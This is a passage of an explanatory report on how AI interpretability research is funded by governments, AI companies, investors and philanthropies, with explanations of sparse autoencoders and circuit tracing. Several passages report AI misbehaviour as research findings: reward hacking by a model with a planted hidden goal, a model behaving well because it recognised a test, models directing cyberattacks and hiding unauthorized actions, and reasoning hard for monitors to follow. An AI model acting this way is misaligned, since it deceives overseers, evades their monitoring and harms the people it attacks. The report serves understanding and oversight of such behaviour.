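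A risk of this arrangement is that the people who write the research agenda, help applicants revise their proposals and work with the winners may share the same assumptions. If they overestimate how well probes work, for example, both the in-house team and grant recipients could rely on the same weak method. Outside reviewers reduce this risk, but they see only proposals that AISI has shortlisted and helped to shape.

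The Alignment Project's grant recipients lack some of the access that AISI's staff have. The project offers them cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, but it does not promise early access to frontier models or their reasoning traces. An outside team could therefore develop a method that works well on open models and still need AISI or a company to test it on the systems that worry the government most.

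### European and Chinese funding

The Tübingen award is British money spent in the European Union. The EU also funds basic research itself through the European Research Council (ERC), which supports projects that individual researchers propose. One ERC grant, Control-LM, helped pay for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a paper on judging AI agents that do interpretability work. AISI also asks for progress on such agents in its agenda.

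A result like this paper can be hard to credit to one government. Besides the ERC, the paper acknowledges Israel's science foundation, an Israeli scholarship, a US Army laboratory grant, an NSF fellowship and DARPA's AIQ program. Hyundai, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the philanthropy Coefficient Giving also contributed. Each of these nine funders could count the paper among its results, although none paid for all of it. The paper is also evidence that some AIQ money reached interpretability research, even though the program's main aim was to find mathematical guarantees.

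ERC applicants choose their own research questions and do not need to show that a government department would use the answers. This suits work on explanation that has no obvious connection to safety tests, such as studies of how doctors or judges understand a model's advice. AISI applicants have less choice of question but get help from people who work on the same problem.

China's National Natural Science Foundation sets a common theme, and researchers apply with projects that fit it. Its plan includes both explainable and generalizable methods, which encourages researchers to build new kinds of AI that people can understand and that work on a wide range of tasks. Britain's AISI has less freedom to wait for new designs because it has to test the models that companies are about to release.

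## Interpretability teams inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ researchers who study the internals of their companies' models. These teams have the models' weights, so they can run experiments that outsiders can't, and they can use far more compute than most university groups. None of the three companies is known to publish a budget for the work. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

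### Size, growth and purpose

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, began a systematic effort to understand neural networks at Google and continued it at OpenAI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the founders then made this work a central part of the new company and focused on language models. In 2021 they developed some of the basic mathematics and software.

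The present size of Anthropic's interpretability team is hard to establish. In an undated job notice, the company said it was adding research engineers and research scientists to the team. Neither Amodei's essay nor Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of the company's safety goals, gives a headcount or a budget. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had at least eight members in December 2025, when eight people signed its statement of priorities. The size of OpenAI's team is unclear.

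In October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it sells shares to the public. Companies normally report research and development spending in such filings as a single figure. Anthropic's figure would combine interpretability with the far larger cost of developing models, so readers could not work out the interpretability team's budget from it.

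Anthropic could easily afford a bigger interpretability team. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. A team that cost $100 million a year would use less than 0.1% of that cash each year.

Anthropic expects practical results from its interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's two main tasks as detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. The team also does basic research on how models think and how they generalize from their training. It now favors projects it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, close to the 12 months DARPA allows for an AI Forge project.

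### Finding concepts in a production model

Anthropic's early work on language models ran into a problem. Some neurons responded to a single concept, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. (Single neurons may be easier to read than this suggests, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.)

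Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the model needs three concepts: hedging, protest music and Texas. It could represent hedging by activity in the first neuron, protest music by activity in the second, and Texas by equal activity in both, in the proportions (0.7, 0.7). Neither neuron then has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three concepts:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activity of one layer, *x*, at each word or part of a word.
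2. They train a second network to rebuild each *x* as a sum of fixed patterns, *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. Each *d* is a pattern of activity that the network learns, each *f* is the strength of that pattern, which cannot be negative, and *b* is a constant. There are many more patterns than neurons.
3. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes the use of many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.
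4. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages that activate each pattern most strongly and give it a label. A pattern with a label is what they call a feature.
5. They turn a feature up or down and observe how the model's output changes.

If both neurons in the example read 1.4, the autoencoder could rebuild that activity as hedging at 1.4 plus protest music at 1.4, for a penalty of 2.8λ. It could also use Texas alone at a strength of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favors Texas because its penalty is lower. The same pressure to use few features causes the gaps that worry AISI, such as an animal feature that does not activate for dogs.

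Anthropic published interpretability results from a small model in October 2023. Seven months later it applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that was several orders of magnitude larger, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. The team found more than 30 million features, including ones for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. It also made a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

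In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (words and parts of words).

If such a project studied a layer of 4,096 neurons, recording the layer's activity for 40 billion tokens would take about 330 terabytes at two bytes a number. An autoencoder with 30 million features for that layer would have about 246 billion weights, since each feature needs 4,096 numbers to detect it and 4,096 more to write it back. That is more than three times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, and researchers usually train several versions to find good settings. A university group could have built the small version of 2023, but whatever its budget, it would have needed Anthropic's permission to build the larger one for Claude.

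Much of the model remained unexplained. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. When OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the autoencoder evidently left out activity that affects performance.

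### Tracing a circuit

Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a catalog of features does not do. In March 2025 they published results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute that does roughly the same computation using features people can interpret. They then ran a prompt, calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak connections, leaving a diagram of the main steps.

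Amodei gives the example of a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The diagram describes the substitute model, and the original might work differently, so the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original with the activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the state as an intermediate step.

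Circuit tracing also suggested that Claude uses some of the same features in different languages. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that the same internal features became active when researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and that larger models shared more features between languages. An expert quoted by IBM had seen similar patterns in other models, so the finding is probably not unique to Claude.

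The researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of their prompts, and the examples they published came from that quarter. Even on short prompts, the method captured a fraction of what the model computed, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of each diagram. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Working through a million of them at two hours each would take about 1,000 researcher-years. Anthropic wants to automate the process for this reason, and DARPA asked universities for automated interpretability in its first list of challenges.

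### What Amodei promised and asked for

Amodei published the essay in April 2025, a month after the circuit results. It mainly argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers cannot rule out deception by watching a model's behavior, since a deceptive model would behave well when watched. They find jailbreaks, tricks that get around a model's safety rules, only by trial and error. Opacity also keeps AI companies out of some markets, such as mortgage lending.

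His long-term aim was a kind of brain scan that would reveal most of a model's flaws. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set itself a more ambitious goal, to have interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

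Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage with customers who need explanations. He also encouraged academics, particularly neuroscientists, to join the field, because data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain.

He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He opposed any requirement to scan models, since it was not yet clear what such a law should require. He also wanted export controls on chips, which he thought would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could use part of that time to make interpretability work.

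| Commitment or request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: detect most model problems by 2027 | No public evidence that it can |
| Anthropic: invest in interpretability startups | Met, with a stake in Goodfire |
| Anthropic: use interpretability to win customers | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI: spend more | Impossible to check without budgets |
| Governments: make companies disclose safety practices | Partly met by a California law of September 2025 |
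| United States: keep strict chip controls on China | A setback in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip |

The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not single out interpretability. Requiring them to disclose their interpretability work might not help much. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that disclosure alone would let the government rank companies' efforts, and suggests that the government start developing standard benchmarks.

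Anthropic's goal is the hardest to judge. "By 2027" could mean this month or the end of next year. The company has not said publicly what would count as "most" problems, and nobody knows how many problems a real model has. The signs so far are not encouraging. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Interpretability helped explain some of these incidents but did not prevent them.

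In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down to wait for safety research, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. But on November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He had called for a slowdown across AI development in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The six-week delay is much shorter than the year or two he hoped to gain from export controls.

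### How Anthropic uses interpretability to assess its models

Before using interpretability on real releases, Anthropic tried it in an exercise. Anthropic reports that one group trained a model with the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, including by exploiting their flaws. The model had learned 52 habits for doing this, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four other teams, who did not know the goal, had to explain the model's behavior. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team failed. It could send the model questions but could not examine its weights or training data.

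The exercise shows that insiders with good access can find a planted flaw. It is weaker evidence of how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data and question the model.

Anthropic later applied the approach in its 2025 pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in a set of scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful acts, but Lindsey's team suspected that it had recognized the scenarios as tests. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved some of the time. AISI later used the same technique on GLM-5.

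By October 2026, Anthropic reported in its roadmap that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. It also described interpretability as an important part of its alignment assessments.

The 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the company a further reason to study its models' internal activity. According to the system card, as cited by Lindsey, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out how to cheat on a task without writing anything down, a monitor that reads its reasoning will miss the plan, but a probe on its internal activity might detect it.

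Amodei warned against using such tools too freely. He compares interpretability to a test set in machine learning, which developers keep out of training so that the score stays meaningful. A company that trains a model to pass its scans may teach the model to hide its problems, as AISI fears with lie detectors. This can also happen gradually. If a company scans 20 versions of a model and releases the only one that passes, it may have selected a version whose faults the scan cannot detect. Developers would need to limit how often they act on the results during training, which is awkward for a team meant to help fix the model.

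The team also investigates failures, and recently examined a group of cybersecurity incidents and a cyber testing incident involving AISI. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act as it did. Commercial pressure probably helps these investigations, since a company whose product attacks someone needs a credible explanation quickly, but it may also tempt the company to prefer an explanation that makes the problem look easy to fix.

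### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. In detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a probe trained directly on the model's activity did better than one that used the autoencoder's features, and the gap was largest on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

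The result matters because detecting harmful prompts is a practical problem on which success can be measured, and a simple probe did better than autoencoders, which are expensive to train. But the comparison favored the probe in one respect, because a probe has to be trained on labeled examples of what researchers want to detect. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The results are therefore a good reason not to build monitors from autoencoders, but a weaker reason to stop using them for exploration.

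By December 2025 the team had broadened this decision into a new approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) write that they had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. They would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, choosing those that suit their skills and measuring progress by experiment. Examples include finding out why a model did something that looks misaligned and building probes that catch dangerous actions.

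Working this way requires stand-ins for future problems. Nobody can yet test a monitor on a superhuman model that hides its goals, so researchers might plant a secret in a current model and see which method uncovers it. Such tests quickly show when a method fails, which is feedback the field had often lacked. However, a team can get better at finding planted secrets without getting better at finding real ones, and it may not notice.

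Anthropic's team reached a similar position in December 2026. Lindsey describes the older agenda as trying to understand a model fully by breaking it into parts and working out how they interact. Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have now given that goal lower priority. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, since models already misbehave and monitoring their written reasoning may soon work less well. A team could accept these reasons and still think the goal was possible. But a team that expected a full explanation within a few years would have had a strong reason to keep pursuing one.

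### Has mechanistic interpretability been worth the effort?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They pointed to more than a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, including the saliency maps that DARPA's teams used and, most recently, sparse autoencoders. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind researchers spent months trying to work out how a 70-billion-parameter model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. The researchers found a partial explanation, which held up less well when they changed the format of the question.

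Hendrycks and Hiscott think this record has a deeper cause. A model needs billions of numbers because its task is complicated, so an explanation short enough for a person to read will probably leave out too much to be reliable. Meteorologists predict storms by studying larger patterns rather than individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same by studying how concepts appear across many neurons and how to control those concepts.

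Amodei replies that each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose problems, even if most of the model stays unexplained. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports him. The researchers learned that the model was behaving better because it recognized a test, and they did not need a full account of the model to do so. OpenAI provided another example in June 2025. Researchers had already found that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely. Using a sparse autoencoder, OpenAI's team traced much of this effect to features for a kind of villainous character, and could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior by adjusting those features.

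These successes counter the claim that the field has produced nothing useful, but they also fit surprisingly well with the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott propose. Suppressing a pattern spread across many neurons is closer to studying weather systems than to following molecules. The two sides disagree most about full reverse-engineering, and on that question the companies' own teams have moved toward the critics' view.

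The Federation of American Scientists mentions the criticism in its memo and replies that safety needs evaluations and control measures as well as interpretability. That is reasonable, but it does not tell a funder how to divide the money. A funder cannot judge whether interpretability has returned too little for the effort without knowing how much effort went in. The companies that did much of the work have not published its cost, so the argument mostly compares the results with what people hoped for. The results of the Claude 3 Sonnet project would look like good value if it cost a few million dollars, but poor value if it cost a hundred times that.

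### What company funding decides

A company that funds interpretability research also controls who can study the internals of its models. Anthropic gives some outside researchers access through its Fellows Program. In one Fellows project, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen, an open model from China, so anyone can check the method on that model, though not on Claude.

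Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such arrangements, including who would pay the evaluators and how they would stay independent. If the evaluators get access to model weights as well as documents, they could repeat the experiments that companies now report on their own models.

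Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic's team publishes most of its work on its own website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The work ranges from full papers to short updates that the team compares to remarks at a lab meeting. Other researchers see the ideas early, but without outside review. The company removed parts of its safety roadmap before publication to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, and it could have the same reasons to withhold interpretability results. For instance, a detailed account of how Claude refuses dangerous requests would help someone who wants to disable the refusals.

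Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders shows that companies do publish failures, and it probably saved other groups a good deal of work. However, the failure concerned a method that many groups used and did not reflect badly on a product. Outsiders cannot tell how often a team finds something worse and keeps it private.

Anthropic presents its techniques as a way to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning, and highlights a tool that translates Claude's internal activity into text. Publication let outside researchers test and criticize such claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, for example, warns of descriptions that are readable but unfaithful.

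Companies can change their priorities much faster than public programs can. DARPA's XAI teams had contracts with planned phases, and NDIF's award runs for four years. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 technical employees from developing and running frontier models to alignment projects. That is about as many technical people as AISI employs in total, and no government could reassign so many specialists in a few weeks. It is unclear how many of them will work on interpretability.

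Anthropic can move people back just as fast, and it can drop even a published goal quickly. In October 2026 it retired the main alignment goal in its roadmap while it considered what should replace it. Under that goal, the company had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately flawed models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. These decisions may be sensible, but a company that funds its own research can make them without consulting anyone outside.

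Buying shares would give the public little influence over such choices. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by its founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the planned sale. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic would generally choose a majority of the directors, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its stated public purpose. These arrangements do not require Anthropic to keep an interpretability team of any particular size.

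Researchers who still want to reverse-engineer a whole model may have to rely more on other funders. DARPA hopes for a broad causal science of model behavior, which is close to the agenda that both company teams have moved away from. Their shift makes DARPA's claim that industry neglects such work more plausible than it was when Amodei wrote his essay. But AI Forge funds work for only a year at a time, so neither it nor company funding currently suits a project that might take ten years.

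## Venture capital and philanthropy

Investors and donors also fund interpretability research. The San Francisco startup Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. In autumn 2026, its researchers reported that most individual neurons in language models have one main function, which would make the models easier to study than most of the field had assumed. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences each announced a large round of AI safety funding in 2025, but it is unclear how much of that money went to interpretability.

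### Who invested in Goodfire

Goodfire began in June 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The dates of its first two funding rounds come from Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, and the amounts come from the company's announcements.

| Round | Date | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Work-Bench and others | Unclear |
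| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures (lead), Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital and others | Unclear |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital (lead), Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others | $1.25 billion |

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor, but the size of its stake is unclear. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) gives the same Series B valuation as the company. If that valuation includes the new money, the round's investors bought 12% of the company.

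OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire outright for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

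At $5 billion, a 12% stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what the Series B investors had paid less than a year earlier. Venture investors can therefore profit from interpretability even if Goodfire never earns much from customers, provided an AI company wants its staff and methods badly enough. Goodfire's Series B announcement gives no revenue figure.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire began with a desktop interface, introduced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that anyone could use to read and adjust the features of a small open model. The company then developed Ember, a platform for customers. By February 2026 it offered what it called a "model design environment" for inspecting a model, changing its behavior and monitoring it in use. Goodfire works closely with a small number of partners, and in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing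 AI* it invites a few more to commission custom models.

Some of Goodfire's customers build or use models for high-stakes work. To show what it can do for them, Goodfire used interpretability while training a language model and halved its hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The company calls this approach "intentional design". Developers normally feed a model data and watch its overall scores, but Goodfire wants to give the model more specific feedback about what to learn and which parts of an answer it got right.

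The other group is scientists whose models may have learned something that people don't know. The company Prima Mente built a model of epigenetic data, which describes chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire studied the model's internals and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Doctors would still need to know how well the biomarkers work in patients.

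Goodfire's other partners include the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, whose DNA models the company has also studied. Before joining Goodfire, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, worked on a similar project in chess. He and his colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

Investors have given several reasons for backing Goodfire. In the company's seed announcement, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed predicted that developers would use its tools as a basic component of AI systems. Work-Bench expects the Series B to pay for research, the next version of the product, and more partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. It also invested because it knew Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, having backed his previous company. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho argues that interpretability will become critical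 as AI takes on more important roles.

This is close to Amodei's argument that opacity keeps AI out of markets such as mortgage lending. If a bank can't use a model because nobody can explain its decisions, a tool that explains them could be worth a good part of the profit the bank would otherwise miss. The business case is weaker because the largest AI companies have their own interpretability teams. But OpenAI approached Goodfire, which suggests that at least one of them wanted more help than its own team could provide.

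### The claim that most neurons have one main job

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they believed a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence for this. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI.

The best-known example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features, and 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

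For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audits counted the two directions, or "poles", separately:

- Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small, related offshoots.
- About 7% had two related jobs.
- The remaining 2–4% were not yet understood.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, though a broader definition of a single job probably contributed too. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata considers this one job with a later extension, but another researcher might count two.

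Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage is only a rough guide, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the researcher includes.

A more detailed paper followed on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each word. They did three main experiments:

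1. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.
2. They traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, then grouped the results into "modes", or kinds of job. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
3. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model then used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire.

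The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, most random passages will be about something else, so a vague description would be enough to tell them apart from passages that activate the neuron. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

Two other results are more convincing. Using only the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. It could also simulate a neuron's strong responses from word to word. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated activity, they recovered 73% of the lost performance that such a substitution could restore.

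### Anthropic's result and other checks

Two weeks later Anthropic published a related finding from its Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a small Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John" to the output.

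Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Goodfire's view but does not confirm the 90% estimate. A neuron that added two unrelated concepts at different times would pass Anthropic's test, but Cammarata might count it as serving two functions.

In January, before either company revived the idea, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could describe a model's computation with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who co-wrote the paper, founded the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

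Goodfire's figures for sparsity, meaning how few neurons a model needs for each token, came from one model, which needed about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts it was using. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% and the smallest 37.9%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest.

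Goodfire's model kept 320 neurons in each layer, so a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 for every word or part of a word. Even if each neuron had a clear label, anyone explaining a particular answer would have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce it.

Several researchers made a similar point in comments on the essay reported by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called the work little more than a hunch. The November paper adds experiments that partly answer Potts's objection, but it does not resolve Hilton's concern, since labeling the neurons is only the start of an explanation. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much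 combinations of neurons matter.

The finding could still save researchers a lot of money, since studying neurons directly does not require training a sparse autoencoder. University groups would benefit most because they have the least compute.

The savings depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as methods that need training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labeled examples. A university group could use neurons to explore a model cheaply, but a company that wants a reliable monitor would probably train a classifier.

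### Has commercial pressure changed the research?

By February 2026, the month of its Series B, Goodfire had retired the public demo and API for its Llama autoencoder. The decision may have been commercial, because a small company that wants a few large customers has little reason to maintain a public tool. It may also have been technical, since Google DeepMind had lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders a year earlier.

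Using interpretability in training is a bigger change. Longterm Wiki reports that safety researchers are debating whether "intentional design" will make interpretability less useful as an independent check. Amodei and AISI have raised the same concern about scans and lie detectors. A developer who trains a model against a hallucination detector would therefore have to check the finished model with methods that were not used in training.

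Commercial incentives favor using interpretability to improve models, because a customer will probably pay more for a better model than for a list of faults. Users would also benefit from fewer hallucinations. But a startup that sells both the training and the test used to evaluate it has an incentive to trust the test's results.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Few university groups could hope for such access. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

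Two of the other groups have a more public role. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests that is meant to provide independent insights to the public as well as the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Goodfire's arrangement may lead to faster fixes because the people who can change the model see the results first, but it gives outsiders less of a check on OpenAI.

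Goodfire still publishes research that others can test. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its models and training data, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and try fixes. The neuron experiments also used open models, so inneratom-ai could test the sparsity result and report its limits within three weeks.

A company whose value depends on interpretability benefits from announcing that networks are easy to understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Anthropic's support for the finding is not fully independent, since Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. The paper by Arora and colleagues is better evidence that the result is more than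 publicity, because it appeared nine months before Cammarata's essay. Commercial pressure has probably affected what Goodfire sells and who can use it, but there is little sign that it has distorted the findings.

### Grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

A philanthropic funder does not need a product or a buyer. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants could ask for anything from a small sum for model credits to start-up money for a new organization.

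The invitation listed 21 research areas. Seven were about making models more transparent, including monitoring a model's internal activity and developing benchmarks for interpretability. Coefficient Giving did not promise to split the money equally among the areas, but an equal split would have given those seven about $13 million.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects the same month. The average of about $370,000 per project was roughly a quarter of the maximum AI Forge award. Like Coefficient Giving's $40 million, the money was for AI safety in general.

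Coefficient Giving also supports interpretability indirectly through NSF's safety program, and Schmidt Sciences does so through Britain's Alignment Project, which makes their total contribution hard to work out. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $1.04 million in interpretability grants, which is almost certainly far too low. If only a tenth of Coefficient Giving's $40 million went to interpretability, that would be nearly four times as much.

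### A company gift for one doctoral student

Companies can also give money to a university without hiring anyone or asking for a product. In October 2026 Mace AI, a small security company, announced a gift to fund one doctoral student's work on interpretability, explainability and safety in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year and is renewable, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. Neither the university nor the company states the amount.

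Mace AI tests other companies' AI agents by attacking them as a hacker would, so it could benefit from better ways to understand why an agent fails. Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, said the company was paying for university research because it could not generate as many ideas on its own. Frank also wants people outside the company to be able to inspect and verify methods for assessing safety (Mace AI, 2026). He is interested in how to measure harm caused by several agents together when none of them does much harm alone.

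A gift like this can support a student who has not yet settled on a method, which would be difficult under a contract with fixed deliverables. But the company has committed to one year of funding and a doctorate usually takes about five, so the lab will need a renewal or another funder well before the student finishes.

### What grants make possible, and the risk of relying on a few donors

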